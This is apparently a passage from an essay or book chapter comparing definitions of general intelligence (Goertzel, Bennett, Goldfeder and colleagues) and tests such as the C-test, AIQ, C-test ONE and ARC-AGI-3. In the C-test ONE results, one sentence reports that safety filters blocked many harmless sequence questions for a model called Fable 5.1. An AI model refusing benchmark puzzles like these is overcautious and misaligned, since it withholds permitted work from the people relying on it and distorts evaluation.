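Goertzel also proposes a measure of how general a system is, based on how evenly its competence is spread over combinations of environments and goals. The measure of evenness is entropy, the same quantity we used for uncertainty in empowerment. An agent that is equally competent in eight equally important situations gets log₂ 8, or 3 bits, while an agent competent in only one gets 0. An agent that is equally mediocre in all eight also gets 3 bits, so the measure keeps breadth separate from level of competence,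 as Musser recommends. But it depends on how we divide up the situations, since we could raise a sailor's generality by dividing "boats" into eight types.

Goertzel wants a definition that fits humans and practical AI systems, which are partly universal and partly specialised. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe argue that this mixture is unavoidable because any general intelligence with limited resources will have some structures that reflect the tasks and environments it was created for. If so, it is reasonable to ask how intelligent a system is in a given setting instead of across every computable environment.

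The setting doesn't have to be human. Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, considers agents that have bodies and interact socially, and hopes to avoid both too much mathematical generality and too much anthropomorphism. A colony of robots that taught each other by pointing and demonstrating could fit this description. But this setting stands out from the others we could write into the formula because people live in it. The formula avoids reference to humans only if we accept that intelligence is always relative to a setting and that no setting is more important than another.

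### A program in two bodies

Bennett thinks that these definitions also go wrong in what they measure. His objection that a program's success depends on its body and surroundings applies to Chollet as well as to Legg and Hutter, since both definitions treat intelligence as a property of software. Bennett writes the result as

f₃(f₂(f₁))

where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware, which turns software into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment, which turns behaviour into success (1) or failure (0). Changing f₂ or f₃ can change the result without any change to f₁.

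Suppose a program outputs 1 when a robot's left sensor detects more light than its right, and 0 otherwise. In one robot, an output of 1 steers it left, towards a lamp. In a second robot, whose wires are crossed, the same output steers it right, into the shade. If the owner wants the robot near the lamp, the program succeeds in the first robot and fails in the second. If the owner wants it in the shade, the results are reversed, so nobody could tell whether the program was any good without knowing both the robot's wiring and the owner's goal.

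Bennett calls the idea of a software mind *computational dualism*, after Descartes, who thought the pineal gland connected the mind to the body. Bennett argues that in AI, a Turing machine has taken the gland's place. Υ's dependence on the reference machine is an example of this problem. Chollet's formula is also affected because it too uses program length.

This is a good objection to measuring a program by itself, but Legg and Hutter could partly avoid it by treating the whole robot as the agent. They would still have to choose a reference machine to weight the environments, and Bennett tries to do without weights. His definition of a task combines the body, the environment and the goals into a purpose and a means of fulfilling it. One system is more adaptable than another if the tasks it can complete are a *superset* of the other's, meaning that it can complete all of those tasks and some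 more.

Here are three robots and the tasks they can complete in the same building:

| Robot | Opens doors | Carries parcels | Climbs stairs | Cleans the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| C | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A is more adaptable than B because it does everything that B does and also climbs stairs. A and C can't be ranked, since only A climbs stairs and only C cleans the pool. A completes more tasks than C, but the number doesn't affect the ranking. This is an advantage, because the number depends on how finely we divide the tasks. If we counted each lane of the pool as a separate task, C would complete more tasks than A, but neither set of tasks would contain the other, so A and C still couldn't be ranked.

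Bennett says his definition also covers efficiency, meaning how quickly a system adapts and how much energy it needs. We can include both by putting limits in the tasks, such as "learn to open an unfamiliar type of door within ten minutes on one battery charge." Such limits avoid the problem with dividing by resources, because a robot gets no credit for using little energy if it fails the task.

However, very few systems can be ranked this way. Suppose there are 20 tasks, and each system has an independent 50% chance of being able to complete each one. The chance that one system's tasks include all of another's is about 0.3%, so only about 0.6% of pairs can be ranked. Real abilities tend to go together, so more pairs could be ranked in practice, but there would still be striking gaps. A bacterium can feed and divide in a drop of pond water, and no person can do that. People therefore aren't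 more adaptable than bacteria on this definition, unless someone decides which tasks are relevant to intelligence and leaves out tasks like these.

Under Bennett's approach, a system should learn by choosing the *weakest* rule that meets the requirements, meaning the one that rules out the least. Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, prefers simple rules, but Bennett argues that simplicity is a property of how a rule is written, not of what it does. For example, if a courier has delivered successfully by bicycle on weekday mornings, "use the bicycle" is weaker than "use the bicycle on weekday mornings" because it leaves the time open. In experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing weak rules instead of simple ones raised the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500%. This is encouraging evidence for the learning method, but arithmetic is a narrow test, and the result doesn't settle which tasks a definition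 should include.

For AGI, Bennett sets the threshold at a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who can set priorities, plan, and carry out useful experiments. This makes the definition refer to humans again. The threshold is also hard to combine with his way of comparing systems. Taken literally, it would require a machine to complete every task a human scientist can, including tasks that need a human body, such as judging whether a chair is comfortable. He presumably means something less strict, but then we need to know which of the scientist's tasks count.

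### Which tasks are important?

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly an agent acquires new skills. They argue that testing skills one at a time would never end, because the number of possible skills is unlimited.

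They say their definition is most similar to Chollet's, but they object to calling it general and to measuring progress against humans. They also criticise Legg and Hutter for emphasising ability over adaptability, which is not entirely fair because Υ also gives higher scores to agents that learn sooner.

Defining intelligence by learning speed alone has the problem that Chollet tried to solve. Suppose one system already knows Turkish and learns Karakalpak in two days, while another that knows no related language takes a week. The first is faster, but it may only have had less to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that they want useful systems, and that a fast learner is useful whatever the reason for its speed. That's fair for a research goal, but a definition of intelligence based on speed would let developers get a high score by building in knowledge.

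It is also unclear whether one system must do all this. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that training a system on several tasks can make it worse at each, and that the AI we use to fold proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. Yet their definition requires a system that can adapt to any human task. The two ideas are compatible if the adaptable system produces specialists, perhaps by training one copy of itself on proteins and another on laundry. We would then call the system intelligent because of the range of specialists it can produce, which is close to what other researchers mean by "general."

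Goldfeder and colleagues limit the non-human tasks to those with utility, to exclude an endless supply of useless ones. They acknowledge that they haven't defined utility, but mention economic value and the agreement of society as possibilities. If utility means economic value, a cure for baldness might be more useful than a cure for sleeping sickness, because the people who want it have more money. A vote might reverse the order, but its result would depend on who could vote. Goldfeder and colleagues think they can leave this debate to others because their argument doesn't depend on its outcome. That may be true of their argument for studying adaptation, but whether a particular system meets the definition depends on what counts as utility.

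Both suggestions also rely on people to judge utility. The definition already takes one set of tasks and a level of performance from humans, so it depends on them more than Chollet's formula does, even though the paper proposing it criticises human-centred definitions. We could define utility as what is useful to the system itself, but then we would have to know its goals, and a system whose only goal was to collect round pebbles would have very few important tasks.

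### What fixes the family of tasks?

The five definitions agree that learning or adapting matters, but they differ in how they settle which tasks count:

| Definition | What fixes the tasks | Where humans can come in |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | A scope and values that someone has to supply | The recommended scope, and ARC Prize's threshold |
| Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources (Wang) | Whatever the system happens to meet | Only as the most typical example |
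| Pragmatic general intelligence (Goertzel) | The weights of a chosen setting | The choice of setting |
| Adaptability (Bennett) | Everything that the systems being compared can do | The threshold for AGI |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | What humans can do, plus other tasks with utility | The tasks, the level and the judgment of utility |

Wang and Bennett avoid choosing weights, so neither can rank most systems. This tradeoff is hard to avoid because, if one system is better at learning songs and another at learning mazes, any definition that ranks them has to specify how much songs and mazes count.

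Measuring learning instead of skill doesn't remove this difficulty, because how fast an agent learns also depends on the task. Rats learn some relationships more readily by smell than by sight, so they would look like fast learners in one experiment and slow learners in another. Measuring efficiency is still an improvement on measuring skill, because it removes the advantage a system gets from built-in knowledge or unlimited practice.

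We could combine this improvement with Legg and Hutter's range of tasks by using all computable environments as Chollet's scope and giving simpler ones more weight. This definition would measure learning without mentioning human tasks, priors or utility. The weights and the amounts of knowledge and experience would still depend on the reference machine, so choosing a different reasonable machine could change which of two systems counts as the better learner.

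## Can a definition that leaves humans out be turned into a test?

Unlike a definition, a test has to produce a score in a reasonable time. This is difficult when the definition covers every computable environment, because there are infinitely many environments, an agent could spend forever in each one, and no computer can calculate all their weights. An examiner who wants to test systems more capable than people also needs the right answers to questions that people can't answer.

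Picking environments at random according to their weights doesn't solve the problem. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) points out that an environment with a complexity of one bit would come up half the time, while complex environments would hardly ever appear. Many simple environments are also useless in a test because they give every agent the same reward.

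### Adding time to length

Several tests replace K with a measure based on work by the computer scientist Leonid Levin in the 1970s. *Levin's Kt* adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of length(p) + log₂ time(p) for which U(p) = x

Here time(p) is the number of steps the reference machine U takes to run program p. Suppose a 100-bit program prints a string in 2⁴⁰ steps (about a trillion), and a 120-bit program prints the same string in 2¹⁰ steps. Their totals are 140 and 130 bits, so the longer program is better by this measure.

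Unlike K, Kt is computable, because we know when to stop running a program. Once we have a program with a total of 130 bits, any better one must be shorter than 130 bits and finish in fewer than 2¹³⁰ steps. That leaves a finite number of cases, but still far too many to check in practice, so a test has to use much simpler strings or accept an upper bound on Kt.

Kt also measures how hard it is to find a program by searching. Levin's search method runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. Finding a 20-bit program that runs for 2¹⁰ steps would therefore take roughly 2³⁰ steps. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 30, which is the program's length (20) plus the logarithm of its running time (10). *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) uses this connection to define a task's difficulty, but that difficulty still depends on the reference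 machine.

### The C-test

In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt to create the C-test, in which people continue a series of letters. One series is

a, a, z, c, y, e, x, …

The first, third, fifth and seventh letters go backwards through the alphabet, with z coming after a. The letters between them, a, c and e, go forwards two at a time, so the next letter is g. This series has a Kt of 12 on the test's reference machine, a very simple computer with three registers that each hold one letter. The easier series a, d, g, j, … has a Kt of 9.

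Each series in the C-test comes from a program, so the examiner knows the answer. But a series can have more than one reasonable continuation. For example, a, b, b, c, c could continue with c if the rule is "write the nth letter n times," or with d if it is "write a once and each later letter twice." *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that the C-test therefore uses a series only if one explanation is much less complex than all the others. Checking this takes a lot of computation. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program required running over 2 trillion programs.

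People who took the C-test solved fewer of the series with a higher Kt, and their scores correlated with their results on an ordinary IQ test. This was encouraging because the difficulty ratings had been calculated without using data on human performance. But in 2003 other researchers showed that a simple program could do fairly well on some IQ tests by applying ready-made rules for common types of series. The C-test also has no interaction, so it doesn't test whether the test-taker can explore an unfamiliar place or carry out a plan.

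The C-test adds up the share of correct answers at each level of difficulty. If all levels count equally, someone who solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets twice the score of someone who solves everything up to difficulty 5. Legg and Hutter's measure instead gives most of the weight to simple environments.

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, recommends extending this approach to interactive tasks and basing difficulty on the complexity of a policy that does acceptably well. An intricate environment that rewards every action would then count as easy. Measuring difficulty this way also makes the choice of reference machine matter less for complex tasks. If a new machine adds 8 bits to a difficulty of 100, the difficulty rises by only 8%, whereas adding 8 bits to an environment's complexity in Legg and Hutter's formula would divide its weight by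 256.

### People against a table

In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive test for any kind of system, including people, animals and machines. They called it an *anytime* test because the examiner can stop whenever they like and still have an estimate, which becomes more reliable with more time. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe its main features:

- It uses a limited number of environments and a limited number of rounds in each.
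- The agent's actions can always affect its later rewards, so no environment becomes a dead end where nothing matters.
- Rewards range from −1 to 1 and balance out, so an agent that acts at random can expect a score of zero.
- The score is the average reward per round, so an agent can't raise it just by playing for longer.

The ANYNT research project built prototypes of this test. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) examined whether the scores reflected the real difference in intelligence between people and a simple program. The program used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation.

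The people and the program faced the same kind of environment, a small world with three, six or nine states. The links between states were random, and the rewards and punishments moved through the world along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated a world's complexity by compressing a description of it with the program gzip.

The people did no better than Q-learning. Nobody thought that a table of numbers was as intelligent as a person, so the result suggested that the test left out something important. Legg and Veness suspect that the worlds had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. A small table can store much of the useful information about a world with nine states, and a person's general knowledge is little help there.

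Another possible conclusion is that people aren't very good at learning in arbitrary environments, as Legg and Hutter had suspected. The experiment can't settle this because its environments were only a tiny and unusual part of the range their definition covers. But it does show that testing people and machines in the same abstract environments isn't enough for a convincing comparison of their general intelligence.

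### Drawing environments at random

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original definition with their *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient*, or AIQ. They generate random programs, use each one as an environment, and average the rewards an agent receives. Short programs come up more often, so simpler environments count for more without anyone having to calculate K.

Legg and Veness's reference machine uses BF, a programming language with only eight instructions, to which they added one that produces a random symbol. For example, the program ",.." reads a number representing the agent's action and writes it twice, first as the reward and then as the observation, so an agent does best by always choosing the action with the highest number. Legg and Veness also run each program with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

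Some programs never finish, so the test discards any that takes more than 1,000 steps in a single round. About 90% of the programs stay within this limit. Discarding the others changes the definition slightly, but a faster computer would allow a higher limit.

Legg and Veness tested several simple agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. After 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents ranked as expected. The random agent came last, followed by one that recorded the average reward for each action but ignored its observations. Three versions of Q-learning did better, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, came first. MC-AIXI learned slowly, so it did not come first in shorter trials.

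The results stayed similar when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or swapped the order of the reward and the observation. This is some evidence that the choice of reference machine matters less for ordinary agents than the worst cases suggest. But these were small changes to one language, and they acknowledge that they tried only one reference machine. They expect a language designed around lists to favour agents that handle lists well, and one designed around logic to favour agents that are good at logic.

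AIQ comes closer than the other tests to measuring intelligence without humans. Its environments are random programs weighted by length, and its zero point is the score of a random agent. Legg and Veness didn't test any people on it, and they couldn't understand many of the environments once the programs reached about 30 symbols.

### A language model as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, returns to the C-test with a new version, C-test ONE, which uses language models as reference machines in place of the simple computer with three registers. A "program" is now a description in ordinary English, such as "the odd numbers," and the model runs it by writing out the sequence. The main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model that anyone can download.

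The length of a description is its cost in bits under the model, calculated in the same way as a predictor's loss. The running time is the number of *tokens*, or pieces of text, that the model processes to get the answer, including its reasoning. The difficulty of a question is then

Kt = the smallest value of cost(p) + log₂ tokens(p)

where p is any description that lets the reference model continue the sequence correctly after seeing its first part. The model calculates the cost of p after reading that part, so p doesn't have to repeat what is already obvious.

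Each question goes through four stages before the test begins:

1. **Generation.** A larger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents a rule on a given theme, such as months or chess openings.
2. **Validation.** Gemini 3.6 Flash follows the rule several times to check that it consistently gives the same sequence.
3. **Checking for rivals.** Gemini looks for shorter versions of the rule and for other rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently. The test shows more terms until every known rival costs clearly more than the best version of the intended rule.
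4. **Certification.** Qwen3-14B tries to continue the sequence with the help of various descriptions. The cheapest successful one gives the question's estimated Kt.

One sequence begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. The rule is to reverse each month's name, keep the first three letters and add the term's number, so the next term is enu6, from June. The simplest full statement of this rule has a complexity of 128.3 bits. Any rival rule must be at least 20.6 bits more complex, for a total of at least 148.9 bits. The simplest rival has a complexity of 159.5 bits, so showing five terms is enough.

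Qwen3-14B couldn't continue the sequence without a hint or with the hint "nth month." It succeeded after 1,792 tokens with the 39.5-bit hint "Month names reversed." Adding the base-2 logarithm of 1,792, about 10.8, gives the question a difficulty of 50.3 bits. This is probably a little too high, because the researchers never tried the shorter hint "Months reversed."

This method lets a weak examiner set questions that stronger systems can't answer, since following a rule is much easier than discovering it. The hardest example that Hernández-Orallo explains in detail has a difficulty of 302.9 bits. Its terms pair the colours of snooker balls with numbers, and the fourth is "brown 71." Brown is worth 4 points, so we multiply 4 by 4 to get 16 and square that to get 256. The digits of 256 add up to 13, and adding the term's number, 4, gives 17, which we reverse to get 71. We would then halve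 an even number, but 71 is odd, so it stays the same. Qwen3-14B could continue the sequence when given the rule, but none of the models tested could continue it from 60 terms alone.

### What the twelve models scored

The process started with 151 questions. Of these, 107 passed validation, 71 had no close rivals, and Qwen3-14B certified 51. Twelve language models then had three attempts per question to give the next five terms of the sequence, and got credit only if all five were right. The models ranged from Qwen2.5-1.5B, small enough for an ordinary laptop, to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra was not tested.

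The rank correlation between a question's difficulty and the models' success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that harder questions always had lower success rates. This is a strong result for a difficulty estimate that doesn't use the test-takers' answers. Running time added very little, since the description term alone gave −0.78. Hernández-Orallo keeps the time term because it may matter more for tasks that need much longer reasoning.

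A model's ability is the difficulty at which its estimated success rate is one half, which is 143 bits for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ten of the models also have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many other benchmarks, and the rank correlation between ability and that score was 0.76. The test therefore measures something related to what other benchmarks measure, though ten models is a small sample. The result for Fable 5.1 is hard to interpret because safety filters blocked many questions and another model seems to have supplied about two-fifths of its answers.

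C-test ONE still has room to measure stronger models. The estimated success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest question is at 380 bits. But only ten questions fall between those two levels, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most of its attempts. With so few questions, its true success rate there could still be above one third.

Questions like the snooker one also raise doubt about what the upper end of the scale measures. Adding arbitrary steps makes a rule harder to discover, but undoing ten of them may not require much more general intelligence than undoing five. A scientist who couldn't solve the snooker puzzle might still discover something important about nature, where the patterns are often simpler but the relevant observations are harder to find.

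### Difficulty depends on culture

A language model learns from human-written text, so using one as the reference machine makes difficulty depend on human culture. "Month names reversed" counts as easy because the model has learned the months from that text. An alien species with a different calendar might find the same sequence almost random, however intelligent they were.

Another question combines Michelin stars, days of the week and the basic tastes. The terms shown include sweet, sour, salty and bitter, and the next taste should be umami. Only four of the twelve models gave the right continuation on most attempts. Many of the others went back to "sweet," which would be correct if there were only four basic tastes. Someone who had never heard of umami could make the same mistake even after working out the rest of the pattern.

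Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the questions are in English and that Western culture dominates them. He also sees an advantage in this, because using a language model as the reference machine makes the choice meaningful to people and relevant to current AI. Researchers could use models trained on other languages and cultures, though those languages and cultures would still be human.

He also repeated the analysis with two other reference models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning. The three rankings of the test-takers were very similar, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, but the difficulty of a particular question could change a lot. The months sequence was 50.3 bits for Qwen3-14B, 113.5 for Qwen3-8B and 127.7 for Phi-4-reasoning. Because all three models learned from human text, the agreement between the rankings doesn't show that a reference machine unrelated to human culture would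 give the same ranking.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning through interaction. A system plays unfamiliar turn-based games without being told the rules or the goal, so it has to explore to work out what its actions do and what it should be trying to achieve. The games require only the basic knowledge that Chollet wanted his tests to assume.

The test measures how many actions a system needs, which is one measure of how much experience it needs to learn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation tested about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline. For each level of a game, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who finished it, so people who gave up don't count. If five players finished in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 actions, the baseline would be 40.

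AI systems improved quickly on this test. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra's best scores in September were 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning between requests.

The standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that it can use its earlier work. At "low" reasoning effort, the second set-up raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had already reported a similar effect on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol.

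The right score depends on what we count as the agent. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so it seems fair to let a machine do the same. If the agent is the model plus its memory system, 99.9% is the relevant score. But ARC Prize also wants to compare models under identical conditions, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes.

Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run at the highest effort setting with its reasoning preserved. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even in games they could solve. Among newer models, ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026.

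ARC Prize still doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Much of life is less predictable and has no clear end point. The games also cover only a small part of the human skills that ARC Prize includes in its definition of AGI.

### Where humans enter each test

Humans can affect a test through its questions, its difficulty scale, or the results that researchers use as a baseline or a check:

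| Test | Questions or environments | Difficulty scale | Baseline or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-test | Letter series like those in human IQ tests | Kt on a simple computer | People's IQ scores |
| ANYNT prototype | Small random worlds | Compressed length of a description | People, whom researchers expected to beat Q-learning |
| AIQ | Random programs in BF | No separate scale, but shorter programs come up more often | A random agent, and the order in which researchers expected agents to rank |
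| C-test ONE | Sequences about human subjects, in English | Kt on a language model trained on human text | Other AI benchmarks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games that people can solve | Trials with people | The median number of actions by people who finished |

AIQ and the ANYNT prototype avoid human questions and difficulty scales, but human judgment still affected how researchers interpreted the results. Legg and Veness were encouraged that the agents they considered more intelligent scored higher. When people failed to beat Q-learning in the ANYNT experiment, the natural reaction was to doubt the test. Both reactions are reasonable, since a test of intelligence should get the clear cases right. But they make it hard for such a test to show that we are wrong about which systems are intelligent, because we can always treat a surprising ranking as evidence against the test.
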